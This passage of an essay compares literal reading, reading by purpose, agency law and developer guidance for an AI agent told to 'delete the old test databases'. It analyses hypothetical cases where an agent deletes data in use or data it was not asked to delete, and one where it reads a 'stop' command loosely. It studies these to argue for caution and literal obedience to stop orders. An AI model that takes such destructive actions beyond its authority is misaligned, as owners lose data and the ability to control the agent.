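Sitkoff (2013) makes a similar point about human agents, such as those who manage other people's money. A principal can rarely say in advance what the agent should do in all circumstances, so taking away the agent's discretion is an inadequate way to prevent abuse. He is mainly concerned that agents will favour their own interests. An AI agent that merely misreads its principal has no such interests, but the instructions it receives are just as incomplete.

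Lieber limits the servant's freedom. He defines interpretation as finding the sense that the author intended to convey, and distinguishes it from conjecture, which begins as the evidence runs out. A servant who decides that the family eats too much meat and brings home cabbages has not interpreted the order. Lieber also doesn't rely on a single test. Eskridge (1995), in *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, places him closest to a "practical reasoning" approach, rather than to theories that centre on one factor, such as the text.

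The servant can supply the eight conditions because he lives in the house. He knows the butcher, has eaten the soup, and will probably hear about it if he buys the wrong cut. The owner's agent may have started running on her server five minutes ago, with no memory of earlier jobs. Interpreting instructions by their purpose suits an agent that knows its principal well. It becomes risky when a new agent fills the gaps just as confidently with what most principals would want.

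Herd and Lieber disagree less than their positions suggest. Both expect an agent to understand more than the words contain, and both forbid it to pursue aims of its own. The servant in Lieber's example fills in the missing conditions and goes to the butcher, while the employee in Herd's example fills them in too but reports them back before doing anything important.

### How the law treats human agents

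American agency law gives human agents two kinds of actual authority, as Open Casebook explains: *express authority* to do what the principal told them to do, and *implied authority* to do whatever is necessary or incidental to that. Both depend on the agent's reasonable understanding, under section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. An official comment on that section, which the American Law Institute quotes from a court's opinion, explains that someone who wants a thing done naturally also wants the agent to take the steps needed to do it.

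The purpose of an order gives the agent authority to use suitable means, but not to pursue new ends. In one of Open Casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase contract. But if the seller is an old enemy of Paul's who has slipped in a clause sending Paul's claims over childhood bullying to a private arbitrator instead of a court, Adam has no authority to accept it. A reasonable person wouldn't think that an order to buy books included giving up a trial over something unrelated. In a similar real case from 2018, a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form, and the court held that he lacked authority.

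An agent's authority can also end without a new order. Under section 3.09 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), it ends when events should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. So a human agent who sees the owner's engineers using test-2024 again has probably lost the authority to delete it.

The law also limits how far an agent may act on its own judgment. Section 8.09 requires agents to stay within their actual authority and to comply with all lawful instructions about their work. If the owner knowingly orders the deletion of archive-old, a human agent who considers this unwise may tell her so but must still delete it. If a statute required the company to keep those records, the order would be unlawful and the duty would not apply.

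These rules leave the agent to judge what is reasonable, and people can disagree about that. They are still more precise than a general request for common sense, because they specify whose meaning counts, what evidence the agent may use, and that the reasons for a task don't permit the agent to do a different one.

### Whether the standard fits software, and who pays

Software fits the legal definition of an agent only by analogy, since a program doesn't agree to anything. Developers could still design software to meet section 2.02's standard of a reasonable person "in the agent's position".

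They would have to decide what "the agent's position" means. A human contractor with the owner's order would know from office talk that the nightly work matters, but might take an hour to go through the connection logs. A program can read the logs in seconds but has no access to office talk. The human standard counts circumstances of which the agent has notice. For software, much would depend on whether that includes only the text already in front of the model or also a log it could easily have opened. The second version is more demanding and seems fairer to the owner, since otherwise failing to check the log could excuse a deletion.

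The rules on liability are harder to apply to programs. A human agent who exceeds his authority breaches a duty to his principal, and the principal can seek compensation. A program has no money and owes no duty, so the owner bears the loss of test-main unless a contract or a law shifts it to the developer or the hosting company.

Outsiders may also have claims against the owner. Under section 7.07, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. This doesn't cover an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If a court applied this rule by analogy, the owner would be liable for a customer's loss if her agent deleted archive-old through an honest misreading, because the agent was trying to do her work. She might not be liable if the agent deleted it for a hidden goal. But the customer loses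 the same records in both cases, and nobody can reliably tell what a program intended.

A simpler rule could hold the user responsible for any harm her agent does with access she gave it. This would encourage her to limit permissions, but it would also make her liable for faults that only the developer could have prevented. Customers could recover their losses more easily, but she would then have to argue with the developer.

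A misread instruction could also leave the owner bound to pay for something she didn't want. Under the rule of *apparent authority*, an agent can bind a principal when an outsider reasonably believes the agent has permission and the principal's own words or conduct led to that belief. DeMott notes that private limits on an agent's authority don't bind outsiders who are unaware of them. Suppose the owner introduces her agent to a hosting company as the one who handles her storage, and it misreads "get us more room" as an order for a five-year contract. If the same rule applied to software, she might have to honour the contract, though the company's belief would be less reasonable if it knew the order came from a program with a history of such mistakes.

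### What two developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written rules that resemble the legal standard. Under both, an agent should not assume an action is permitted just because the words allow it. Anthropic's constitution focuses on what the person wants, at several levels, while OpenAI's account of its Model Spec puts more emphasis on how the action will affect everything else.

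Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules would usually agree about test-main. The owner assumes that nightly work will continue, which makes its continuation a background standard in Anthropic's terms. Stopping that work would be a serious side effect in OpenAI's terms.

They could lead to different choices about the automatic copies of test-2024. If the agent knows that the owner wants to free storage, her final goal is a reason to delete the copies too. A rule about side effects is a reason to leave them, because she asked only for the database to be deleted and may be relying on the copies to restore it. A careful engineer could defend either choice under either set of rules. Anthropic's example of a model that notices extra bugs while fixing one suggests deleting the database and telling the owner about the copies.

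### Four decisions on the owner's server

The standards give different answers to "Delete the old test databases" depending on which gap the agent has reached.

| Situation | Words alone | Lieber's reading by purpose | Agency law | Herd's "do what I mean and check" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| test-main is years old, and a log shows that the company uses it nightly | Delete | Keep | Keep, if the agent has notice of the log | Propose keeping it and confirm |
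| archive-old sits among the tests, and the agent hasn't looked inside | Delete | Look inside, then keep | May permit deletion, if nothing gave a reasonable person cause to look | Ask before deleting |
| Copies of test-2024 fill the disk, and the owner has said she needs space | Keep the copies | Probably delete them | Delete them only if her stated aim reasonably includes it | Point them out and ask |
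| Engineers started using test-2024 again after the order | Delete | Keep | Keep, if the agent should realise that she would no longer agree | Report the change and ask |

For test-main and the revived test-2024, an agent would protect the data under any standard except following the words alone, as long as it had checked who was connected. Whether the agent gathers the facts matters more here than whether it reads the instruction literally or by its purpose.

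In the archive-old case, the law can excuse an agent that Herd's standard would have stopped, because courts developed the reasonable-person test partly to decide who is at fault after a loss. A standard meant to prevent losses should therefore require more care than one meant to assign blame.

The copies are the only case in which reading the order by its purpose deletes more than the words require. Mistakes there are also the hardest to repair, because she would use the copies to restore the database. This suggests that an agent can safely use purpose to narrow a destructive order, since if it wrongly keeps a database, the owner only has to store it and ask again. The agent should widen such an order only if she agrees or the task can't be done without the extra deletion.

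This asymmetry reverses for commands that stop or restrict the agent. An agent that reads "stop" as "stop after this batch" could destroy the database the owner was trying to save. Such commands are short and easy to obey literally, as Shah's outer layer would.
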